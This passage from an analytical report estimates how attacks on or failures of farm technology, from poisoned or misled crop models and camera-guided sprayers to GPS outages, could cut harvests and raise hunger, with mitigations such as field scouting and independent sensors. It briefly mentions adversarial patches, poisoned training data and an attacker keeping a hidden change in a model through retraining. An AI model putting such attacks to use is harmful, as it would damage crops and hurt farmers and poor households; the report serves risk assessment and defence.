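| Rockwool (roots grow in mineral fibre) | 6–24 hours |
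| Coconut fibre | 12–48 hours |

The grower has less time when there is less water around the roots. Vakhnovskyi gives these ranges without reporting trials of his own, and they would vary with plant size and weather.

The ranges also show how often somebody needs to check. If a fault can begin at any moment, a grower checks every C hours, and damage starts after T hours, the share of faults found too late is

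u = 1 − T/C

as long as T is less than C. With one check a day, a grower would find about 88 percent of faults too late in a nutrient-film system that lasts three hours, and 50 percent in rockwool that lasts 12. A coconut-fibre system that lasts 24 hours would just survive, if the repair took no time. No practical schedule of visits would save an aeroponic crop, which needs an automatic alarm and a backup pump.

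Climate faults usually take longer to do damage. Vakhnovskyi estimates that grey mould first appears two to three days after the air becomes too humid, and powdery mildew after three to seven days. He expects total crop loss within three to seven days if ransomware locks every control in a greenhouse. Heat can do damage faster, and he warns that a greenhouse without climate control in summer can reach lethal temperatures within an hour. High temperatures can also damage tomato pollen, so plants that survive may produce fewer fruits.

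His financial estimates are little guide to food losses because much of the damage is to cannabis, which he prices at $1,000 to $3,100 a pound. A 10,000-square-foot room holds a harvest worth about $1.65 million. Some of the worst losses come from biology peculiar to cannabis and wouldn't apply to lettuce. The figures are also sometimes inconsistent. At one point he equates a four-hour failure of heating and cooling with the loss of a whole $1.65 million harvest, although his own timeline for a complete lockout allows at least three days.

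### The solar storm of May 2024

Accidents offer some evidence of what happens when many farms lose the same technology at once. On 10 May 2024, the strongest geomagnetic storm in 20 years disrupted satellite navigation across the American Midwest while farmers were planting corn. Charged particles in the upper atmosphere interfered with the signals that tractors use to steer (John Deere, *Older GPS Receivers Disrupted by Solar Storm*).

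Griffin, Knipp and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of the Gannon Storm on corn production across the Midwestern USA*, estimated the damage with a chain much like the one above:

loss per farm = yield penalty per acre × acres planted per hour × hours lost

According to planning figures for the eastern Corn Belt, corn planted in the week of the storm could reach 98 percent of its full yield. Planting one week later lowers that to 94 percent, and each of the next two weeks of delay lowers it by another 10 points, to 84 percent and then 74 percent.

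In Illinois, where the average yield is 203 bushels an acre, planting three weeks late reduces the yield by 48.7 bushels an acre. A 16-row planter covers about 21.2 acres an hour, so the roughly four hours that farmers reported losing would leave about 85 acres unplanted. If those acres were planted three weeks late, the farm would lose 4,132 bushels, worth about $16,500 at $4 a bushel. With a 12-row planter and a one-week delay, the loss would be about $2,100.

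To extend the loss from one farm to the region, Griffin and colleagues needed the number of farms whose guidance failed. Nobody had counted them, so they assumed that between 25 and 75 percent of the Midwestern farms with satellite guidance had a vulnerable system, or 39,580 to 118,735 farms. Their estimate of the total loss ranged from $69.6 million to $1.7 billion.

The top figure is 24 times the bottom one, mostly because of the length of the delay, which changes the result sixfold. The number of farms changes it threefold, and the size of the planter changes it by a third. Griffin's *SpaceWx Economics* shows the effect of delay for the same 118,735 farms: $282 million if they planted the missed acres one week late, $988 million after two weeks and $1.7 billion after three.

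None of these figures comes from comparing harvests on affected and unaffected farms. A farmer who worked late and caught up within the week lost nothing, so the true total could be below the published range. The top of the range may also be too high. Other research in Illinois estimated the penalty for a three-week delay at 10 points instead of 24, partly because it left out the difficulty of harvesting late corn. Using 10 points across the region would cut the maximum to about $700 million.

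Press reports usually give a single number for the loss. Farm Progress (2024) reported $500 million soon after the storm, and High Plains Journal's *Could last year’s Gannon space storm and GNSS outage impact farmers again?* (2025) gives $565 million. farmdoc daily's early analysis, *How Will the GPS Outage on May 10 Affect US Farm Profitability?*, proposed extrapolating from a calculation for the 2011 season, in which losing half a day of planting cost one farm $2,684. Griffin acknowledges that the half-billion-dollar figure had circulated widely in talks and the media, and presents the later report as a transparent account of the method.

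MPR News' *Gannon solar storm cost corn growers a billion dollars* (2026) gives an average loss of $17,000 for affected farms in the High Plains. That is probably too high, because the 2025 report's worst cases for Kansas and the Dakotas are between about $10,300 and $11,800. The $17,000 figure nearly matches that report's worst case for Illinois.

The storm had little visible effect on the national crop. USDA (2025) reports a record corn yield of 179.3 bushels an acre for 2024, though it might have been slightly higher without the storm.

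According to MPR News, many farmers first suspected a mechanical fault and learned the real cause only by talking to friends. A Minnesota farmer said her planting tractor had no switch for manual operation. Other farmers kept planting but got crooked rows, and their planters could no longer shut off individual rows over ground they had already sown.

Some of the harm from an error at planting can stay hidden until harvest, so a farmer might think planting had gone well and discover the loss months later. Peanuts grown without the most precise guidance lose 11 percent of their yield, according to Griffin, Thompson and Porter, because the digger later has to find the line of the buried crop.

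### Two days without a satellite

Eastern Australia had a similar accident in April 2023, when a communications satellite lost power for 45 hours at the start of winter-crop sowing. The positioning satellites still worked, but many tractors depended on the failed satellite for the corrections that make steering accurate to about two centimetres. The Land's *Inmarsat satellite failure* reports that some machines also stopped metering seed and fertiliser, so farmers using them could not sow even if they steered by hand.

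Farms with their own base stations carried on as normal. Others switched to less accurate guidance, steered by hand or followed permanent wheel tracks. FarmPoint's *Questions raised about reliance of satellite technology for farming* (2023) describes farmers going back to older methods to keep planting and spraying. Industry leaders called the timing "horrendous", according to The Land, but a grower quoted by Stock Journal said that sowing wasn't yet fully under way and an outage of a couple of days had caused few problems. He worried more about an outage lasting weeks, or criminals demanding a ransom at seeding time. None of these accounts estimates how much grain the farms lost.

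Australia's east coast was vulnerable because it temporarily had no spare satellite. The operator had retired one in 2020, and its replacement was in orbit but not yet in service. A Deere manager therefore advised growers not to spend tens of thousands of dollars on backup equipment just before the spare became available. A rough calculation supports his advice. A farm that expected to lose $16,500 once in ten years would lose $1,650 a year on average, so a $20,000 backup would take about 12 years to pay for itself.

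Estimates for a longer outage are far larger and come from a different method. *Economic Benefits of the Global Positioning System (GPS)* (O'Connor, Gallaher and colleagues, 2019), a study by the research institute RTI, combined the views of nearly 200 specialists with surveys, national statistics and economic models. NIST, which sponsored the study, summarises the result as a cost to the United States of $1 billion a day, or up to 50 percent more if the outage lasted several weeks in planting season. The Office of Space Commerce's *DOC Study on Economic Benefits of GPS* puts the 30-day total at up to $45 billion. These figures cover the whole economy, but Griffin and colleagues also cite the study for farm revenue losses of $8.5 billion in corn and $15 billion across six crops.

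The storm and the satellite failure both stopped machines, so farmers could see that something was wrong even if they didn't know what. An attacked model would keep running and produce plausible outputs. The accidents are therefore good evidence of the harm from losing a few hours in a critical week, but they probably understate how long a false output could go unnoticed.

A stuck moisture probe or a wrong frost forecast would be a closer parallel, because the grower keeps receiving believable information. A useful natural experiment would need to compare yields in fields where growers acted on the false information with yields in similar fields where they didn't. A record of the false readings alone would show only that the first step of the chain had happened.

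### Breaking the chain on the farm

The cheapest check is to walk the field. If 5 percent of plants have visible symptoms and a scout examines 20 at random, the chance of finding at least one sick plant is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

With 60 plants it rises to about 95 percent. Diseases often begin in patches, so the scout should choose plants from across the whole field, not just near the gate. The scout also has to judge the leaves without the app, because the same model could repeat the error.

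A farmer can check a camera-guided sprayer by spraying one entire strip and comparing it with the rest of the field a week later. If many more weeds survive outside the strip, the cameras are missing them, and there may still be time for a second pass. This works only with a herbicide that the crop tolerates. The check also reveals dirty lenses and bad settings, so it is worth doing even on farms that don't expect an attack.

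A second sensor helps if it can fail separately from the first. Suppose an attacker has a 10 percent chance of falsifying any one soil probe. If two probes have separate connections, the chance of falsifying both is only 1 percent. If both send their data through one gateway, and the attacker has a 10 percent chance of compromising it, the chance of falsifying both is 10 percent. When two probes disagree, the grower also needs a third probe or a handheld meter to tell which is wrong.

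Limits on what a machine may do can reduce the damage from an error that nobody has noticed. For example, an irrigation controller could have a fixed daily minimum and maximum amount of water that the learned model can't change. Vakhnovskyi recommends a similar safeguard for greenhouses, with limits on how fast a controller's tuning can change, enforced close to the equipment and independently of the neural network. But tight limits can also block the right response to a heatwave, and they don't stop a harmful combination of settings that are each within range.

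Yao and colleagues suggest another kind of limit for sprayers, a minimum dose applied everywhere. In their simulation of a one-acre field, varying the dose with weed density used up to 45.1 percent less herbicide than uniform spraying. Adding a base dose of 10 percent of the normal amount reduced the maximum saving to 40.6 percent, but the whole field would still receive some herbicide if the camera-guided part failed. The simulation did not measure how many weeds died, however, and a tenth of the normal dose may not kill many.

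Crop growth can expose false readings. The cameras that Vakhnovskyi suggests for checking growth would measure plant height, leaf area and canopy colour. If the sensors report ideal conditions but the plants are falling behind, the grower has reason to test the sensors. A pest or poor seed could cause the same shortfall, so slow growth doesn't prove that the readings are false. Growth also takes days to diverge measurably, which may be soon enough to catch a gradual fertiliser error but not a pump failure that dries out roots in hours.

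Vakhnovskyi advises growers who suspect an intrusion to cut the outside connection but leave the local climate controls running, instead of shutting everything down as offices usually do. The advice also includes switching the affected equipment to manual and sending people in with handheld thermometers and other meters. That requires equipment with a manual mode and staff who have practised using it. MPR News reports that farms have made no widespread upgrades since the 2024 storm to prevent a repeat.

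## How large a loss the food supply could suffer

Stocks, trade and other growers can usually replace a farm's lost crop, but often at a higher price, which some households can't pay.

### From lost grain to hunger

Stored grain is the quickest replacement for lost food. In recent years the world has ended each season with enough cereals for about three and a half months of normal use. Importers can't count on all of it, because China holds more than half of the stored corn and about half of the wheat, and exports very little of either. Reserves of fresh food are much smaller and depend on equipment that can fail. Apples, for example, keep for months in sealed rooms with little oxygen. PNNL, a US government laboratory, warns that a cyberattack on such a room could ruin a year's supply of fresh apples (PNNL, 2023).

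Farmers elsewhere can also grow more. Brazil plants most of its corn between January and March, a few months after the American harvest, so its farmers can respond quickly to a poor one by planting more. An expert quoted in Advanced Science News' *Just how secure is the global food supply?* says that "farm households respond to economic incentives." Buyers can use less or switch to other crops. More than a third of American corn goes to ethanol plants and much of the rest feeds animals, and both uses shrink when corn becomes expensive. Many families can eat rice or cassava instead of wheat.

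Prices rise until these adjustments close the gap. As a rough rule,

price rise ≈ q / r

where q is the percentage of supply still missing after stocks have filled part of the gap, and r is how many percent buyers and other farmers together adjust for each 1 percent rise in price. People cut back very little on staple foods, so r is small. If r is 0.1, a 1 percent shortage raises the price by 10 percent. If stocks fill half the gap, the rise is 5 percent.

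Export bans can make a small loss much larger for importers. Suppose a country harvests 30 million tonnes of wheat and exports 10 million. Disease destroys 3 million tonnes, and the government bans exports to keep bread cheap at home. Foreign buyers lose 10 million tonnes, more than three times what the disease destroyed. Governments can also ban exports without a bad harvest. The world price of rice roughly tripled within about six months in 2007 and 2008, despite a record world crop, after India, Vietnam and others restricted exports and importers rushed to buy. A convincing false harvest forecast could therefore do harm if governments acted on it.

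The same price rise affects households very differently. The share of income that a household loses is roughly

f · k · p

where f is the share of income it spends on food, k is the share of the food's retail price that pays for the crop itself, and p is the rise in the crop's price. Americans spend roughly a tenth of their disposable income on food, and only about 15 cents of each food dollar reaches the farm. If crop prices rise by 50 percent, an average household loses

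0.10 × 0.15 × 0.50 = 0.75%

of its income. Now take a poor family that spends 60 percent of its income on food, mostly plain flour, with the grain making up 60 percent of the price. It loses

0.60 × 0.60 × 0.50 = 18%

Such a family may have to give up eggs and vegetables, skip meals or sell an animal it needs. Some families in rich countries can also barely afford enough food. *Scoping Potential Routes to UK Civil Unrest via the Food System* (Jones, Bridle and colleagues, 2023) cites a charity's finding that a quarter of British households with children experienced food insecurity in September 2022, when there was no national food shortage.

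### What past shocks did

Three recent shocks show how loosely hunger follows the number of tonnes lost.

| Shock | Grain lost | Price change | Effect on hunger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian heatwave, 2010 | About 20 million tonnes of wheat, a third of Russia's harvest | Wheat rose 60–80% in about two months | Unrest over bread prices in Mozambique; no reliable count of people who went hungry |
| US drought, 2012 | About 102 million tonnes of corn, 27% of the expected harvest | Corn rose by more than half in about two months | No visible jump in global estimates |
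| War in Ukraine, 2022 | About 30 million tonnes of grain, a third of Ukraine's harvest | World cereal prices rose 17% in one month | UN forecast of 8–13 million more undernourished people; the global total barely changed that year |

The American drought removed the most grain, about 11 percent of the corn forecasters had expected the world to produce. American exports fell by half and ethanol plants used less corn. Food prices in the United States rose by only 2.6 percent in 2012 and 1.4 percent in 2013. Rice harvests were good in the year of the drought, which protected many poor families in Asia.

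Russia lost far less grain but banned wheat exports in August 2010, and buyers feared that other countries would follow. Jones and colleagues write that the resulting price rise contributed to disorder in Mozambique and played a role in the Arab Spring. Both also had political causes, so it is hard to say how much of the unrest was due to wheat prices.

In 2022, prices jumped months before Ukraine's smaller harvest came in. The war had closed Ukraine's ports with more than 20 million tonnes of grain in store, and it also raised fuel and fertiliser prices. The harvest shortfall of 30 million tonnes was only about 1 percent of the world's cereals. By the end of the year, wheat prices had returned to about their pre-war level, after an agreement reopened some ports. Hunger increased in Africa and western Asia, but improvements elsewhere kept the global total stable.

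To match the 2012 drought, an attacker would have to remove 27 percent of the American corn harvest. *Investigating The Implications of Cyberattacks Against Precision Agricultural Equipment* (Freyhof, Grispos and colleagues, 2025) estimates what a single field might lose. In its scenarios, an intruder takes over a fertiliser applicator on a 100-acre corn field in Nebraska, and a standard formula converts each acre's nitrogen into yield. Without an attack, the field would produce 16,983 bushels. One scenario reduced the yield by 10 percent and the farmer's profit by about $13,000, and another reduced the yield by 25 percent. Even if every corn field in the country lost 25 percent, the total loss would be slightly smaller than the drought's.

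Ukraine's loss is a smaller benchmark, equal to about 8 percent of the 2024 American corn harvest. In the hypothetical case of the disease-diagnosis app, the region would lose 3 percent of its crop even if every grower used the app. To reach 8 percent, the attacker would also have to make every diagnosis wrong, and growers would have to miss 40 percent of the errors instead of 30.

Camera-guided spraying still covers too little land for an attack on it to cause a loss of this size. Farmers used See & Spray on five million acres in 2025, which would yield about 23 million tonnes if all of them grew corn with average yields. Even an attack that destroyed every plant there would remove less grain than Ukraine lost. If uncontrolled weeds instead took 34 percent of the yield, the potential loss that Cardoso-Monteiro and Christensen cite, the loss would be about 8 million tonnes, or 2 percent of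 the national corn harvest.

That limit may not last. At a 34 percent loss per field, an attack would have to ruin weed control on about 19 million acres of corn to match the loss from Ukraine. Use of See & Spray grew fivefold between 2024 and 2025, and another fivefold increase would bring it to 25 million acres, though that total would include soybeans and cotton. For the loss to be that large, every affected farmer would still have to leave the weeds alone all season.

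The solar storm of May 2024 is a useful comparison because it disrupted a technology that farmers use on far more land. Griffin and colleagues estimate the corn loss at between 17.4 million and 424 million bushels. The top figure is about 11 million tonnes, roughly a third of Ukraine's loss. They call the national effect negligible, at one to two bushels per planted acre. Their top figure works out to 4.7 bushels per acre, which is still under 3 percent of an average yield.

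### Estimates of much larger losses

The largest published estimates of lost food come from studies of failures far broader than an attack on a machine learning model. In *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023) studied how a global loss of electricity would affect harvests. They list coordinated cyberattacks on power grids, solar storms, nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere and an extreme pandemic as possible causes, but they don't consider attacks on farm machine learning.

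Moersdorf and colleagues divided the world's farmland into small grid squares and compared yields of corn, rice, soybeans and wheat, which supply 57 percent of the calories people eat. They used a statistical model to relate each square's yield to its fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation and machinery, while allowing for climate and soil. They then lowered those inputs to match the catastrophe. In the first year, electric irrigation pumps stop and farmers have only about a tenth of their usual fertiliser and pesticides, but tractors keep running on stored diesel. After that, the fuel, fertiliser and pesticides run out, and farmers rely on draught animals and manure.

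| Crop | Yield loss in the first year | Yield loss once stocks run out |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Corn | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

Soybeans do better at first because they take nitrogen from the air. These predictions come from comparing places, which can confuse cause and effect. For example, the model predicts that rice yields would rise by more than 10 percent without pesticides, likely because its data come from places where farmers spray most when pests are worst. The team also had no global data on improved seed varieties and says that leaving them out probably makes the predicted losses too small.

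An attack on crop models would do much less damage, because farmers would still have power, fuel and fertiliser. The results are more useful as a warning about which inputs farms depend on. Moersdorf and colleagues also estimated the effect of reducing a single input from its highest level to its lowest. Reducing pesticides alone cut wheat yields by 39 percent but had no comparable effect on the other three crops. Of the four, wheat would therefore be most at risk if farmers came to rely on a few models to decide when to spray.

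A month without satellite navigation is closer to a failure of farm technology. C4ISRNET's *30 day GPS outage could cost US industry 45 billion* (2019) reports that specialists agreed, for the RTI study of GPS by O'Connor and colleagues, that a 30-day outage would be "devastating". The study estimated an average revenue loss of 17 percent across six American crops. A harvest loss of that size would be far worse than the solar storm and could affect world prices. But revenue and harvest can fall by different amounts, because a shortage raises the price of whatever farmers still have to sell. The study also concerns a visible failure of navigation, in which no machine learning models are misled.

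Jones and colleagues come closest to asking about AI and hunger together, in a survey of 58 British food specialists between April and June 2023. They asked how likely it was that civil unrest would injure more than 30,000 people in the UK in one year. Fifty-nine percent put the chance of this happening in the next ten years below 20 percent, 38 percent chose 20 to 50 percent, and 3 percent chose 50 to 80 percent. The researchers then asked the specialists to suppose that food problems had contributed to such unrest, and to pick up to three causes.

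More than 80 percent of the specialists thought distribution problems would be a likelier cause within ten years than too little food in the country. Britain had a small example in 2020, when shops ran short of flour although mills had plenty. Most mills supplied bakeries and wholesalers in tankers or large sacks, and couldn't quickly pack enough small bags for households. Two-thirds of the specialists chose extreme weather as a cause of a distribution problem within ten years, and about 20 percent chose "computer virus, rogue AI or similar".

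That 20 percent is the share of specialists who, assuming the crisis had already happened, put a very broad category among their top three causes, so it is not a probability. The category includes an ordinary computer virus that stops a supermarket's deliveries, and the answers don't show how many specialists had AI in mind, let alone a misled crop model. Several specialists also stressed that causes would probably combine, so a computer failure might matter most during a flood or a strike.

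Only *Interconnected and resilient* (Osman and El-Gendy, 2024) explicitly includes attacks on machine-learning models, and its subject is world trade. It uses a computable general equilibrium model, which simulates how prices, production and trade adjust across whole economies after a shock. The attacks it covers include adversarial inputs and poisoned training data, and one example is a misled stock-control system that causes shortages. It reports significant falls in national income and trade, which are smaller if companies can change suppliers or production methods.

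Those results are of little use for estimating farm losses, because an economic model takes the size of the initial shock as an input, and no one has measured it for attacks on crop models. Investigators traced the worldwide spread of the malware that disabled Mondelez's computers in June 2017 to a known Windows flaw and stolen passwords, although Osman and El-Gendy blame AI for the attack. Freyhof and colleagues come closest to an economic model of a cyberattack on precision farming, but their analysis covers one hypothetical field, assumes that the break-in succeeds and doesn't involve a machine learning model.

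### Could one attack do that much damage?

Those who expect large losses point first to the small number of suppliers. Farmers suing Deere over repairs say it has 53 percent of the American market for large tractors. Griffin and colleagues write that automated steering guides machines on 72 percent of American planted land, and most of the correction services they list belong to a few brands. The brands' equipment also overlaps. NovAtel makes receivers for Case IH and others that work with OmniSTAR, a separate correction service. Tzachor and colleagues warned of the same kind of dependence among farms that share a few machine-learning platforms.

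Most automated steering follows satellite positions and needs no learned model, so this concentration mainly creates a risk of ordinary failures. That may change, because developers of autonomous cotton harvesters want to guide the next generation with cameras and AI to avoid depending on GPS, according to farmdoc daily. The harvesters would then keep working through a solar storm, but if they all used one vision model, they would all make the same mistakes.

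Shared software can also fail everywhere at once. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew the update after just over an hour, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. A sprayer maker could send out a corrected model quickly once it knew about a fault. But if the sprayers kept running and seemed to work normally, finding the fault could take weeks.

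Farms differ far more than office computers do. They grow different crops on different soils, plant on different dates and choose different settings, so a printed patch or an altered photograph that works in one field may fail in the next. This variety offers less protection if an intruder replaces the model, because the replacement could be bad at recognising weeds in general. But a model that fails in thousands of fields is much easier to notice, because farmers tell one another about problems, as they did during the solar storm.

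Once farmers know about the problem, they need time and supplies to recover. Weeds and many diseases take days or weeks to do serious damage, so farmers have more time to respond than they would if a refrigerator were hacked. But if thousands of farms needed a second spraying in the same week, local dealers might run out of herbicide and contractors might have no free machines. A farmer who could easily fix the problem if no other farms were affected might then have to wait.

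An attacker could make that harder by striking in a busy season. USDA describes several attacks on farm cooperatives that the FBI recorded around the autumn harvest of 2021 and before planting in 2022. Most of these attackers wanted a ransom, so they had reason to strike when a delay would harm their victims most. However, a hidden fault in a crop model would give them little to bargain with.

Saboteurs don't need a victim who can pay. Canelakes (2026), in *'Of extreme gravity'*, reports that the attacks on refrigeration controllers spread from France to seven more countries, and that five American agencies have warned US operators. But those attacks showed that saboteurs have quicker ways to spoil food than misleading a crop model.

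An attack would be most dangerous in a year when food was already scarce. Suppose it removes 3 percent of a crop. In an ordinary year, stocks cover two-thirds of the loss, so the market is short by 1 percent and, with r at 0.1, the price rises by 10 percent. If a bad harvest has already used up the stocks, the market is short by the full 3 percent and the price rises by 30 percent. Researchers writing in The Conversation argue that strain on the food supply also gives attackers a stronger reason to act.

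Such an attack would be hard to plan within one season, because farmers control weeds in spring and early summer, before anyone knows whether drought will ruin the harvest. The attacker could wait for a spring when stocks are already low, but would have to keep a hidden change in the model while engineers retrained it and replaced old versions. A state might manage this. It would also know that farmers plant more when prices are high, so the next harvest could make up some of the loss.

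Specialists interviewed by Morrison in November 2026 doubted that a single incident would cause systemic food shortages, but they expected significant disruption to supply chains if attackers struck at a critical time or hit technology that many companies share. The acreage figures support their doubts about shortages, at least for current attacks on models, because no camera sprayer yet controls enough land to cause a loss like Ukraine's. Those figures could change within a few years. Fear of a shortage can also raise prices, so a publicly known attack on a major supplier might raise them before anyone had measured the harvest.

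### Small farmers in poorer countries

Farms smaller than two hectares make up about five in six of the world's farms and produce roughly a third of its food. Few of them use automatic sprayers or climate computers, so most attacks on farm machinery wouldn't affect them directly. Moersdorf and colleagues predict the smallest yield losses in Africa, about 26 percent, because many of its farms already use little fertiliser, fuel or electricity. They warn that failures elsewhere would still affect countries with such farms through trade.

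A smaller percentage loss can cause more hunger when it falls on families who eat most of what they grow. Suppose a family harvests 1,000 kilograms of corn and eats 900 in a year. If it loses a fifth of the crop, it has 800 kilograms left and runs out about six weeks before the next harvest. It must then buy food when local prices are usually highest. Many small farmers buy more food than they sell even in normal years, so a price rise caused by an attack in another country would hurt them too.

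These farmers are directly exposed to machine learning mostly through the advice they receive. In many African countries one public adviser serves more than a thousand farms, so a phone service may be the only expert help a farmer can get. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry texted about 38 million farmers forecasts of when the monsoon would arrive, based partly on AI weather models. A farmer who plants too early can lose the seedlings if the rain stops.

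Searches found no published estimate of how much food small farmers would lose if such a service misled them. Suppose a false forecast reached all 38 million farmers, a tenth of them (3.8 million) acted on it, and each of those lost a fifth of the crop. If the farms were of equal size, the combined harvest of all 38 million would fall by 2 percent. India's government keeps large grain stocks and gives free grain to about 800 million people, so it could probably cover the gap. In a country without such a programme, many of the affected families might go hungry while national production looked almost normal.

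An attacker would probably find it easier to send false text messages than to manipulate the weather model. Farmers also watch the sky, ask their neighbours and often plant several crops on different dates, and those who have had bad advice before may ignore the message. These habits protect them less when the problem is unfamiliar, such as a new disease, or when their neighbours use the same service. A ministry could reduce the risk by having local advisers check each forecast or treatment recommendation before it goes out, and by broadcasting corrections on the radio, which also reaches farmers without smartphones.
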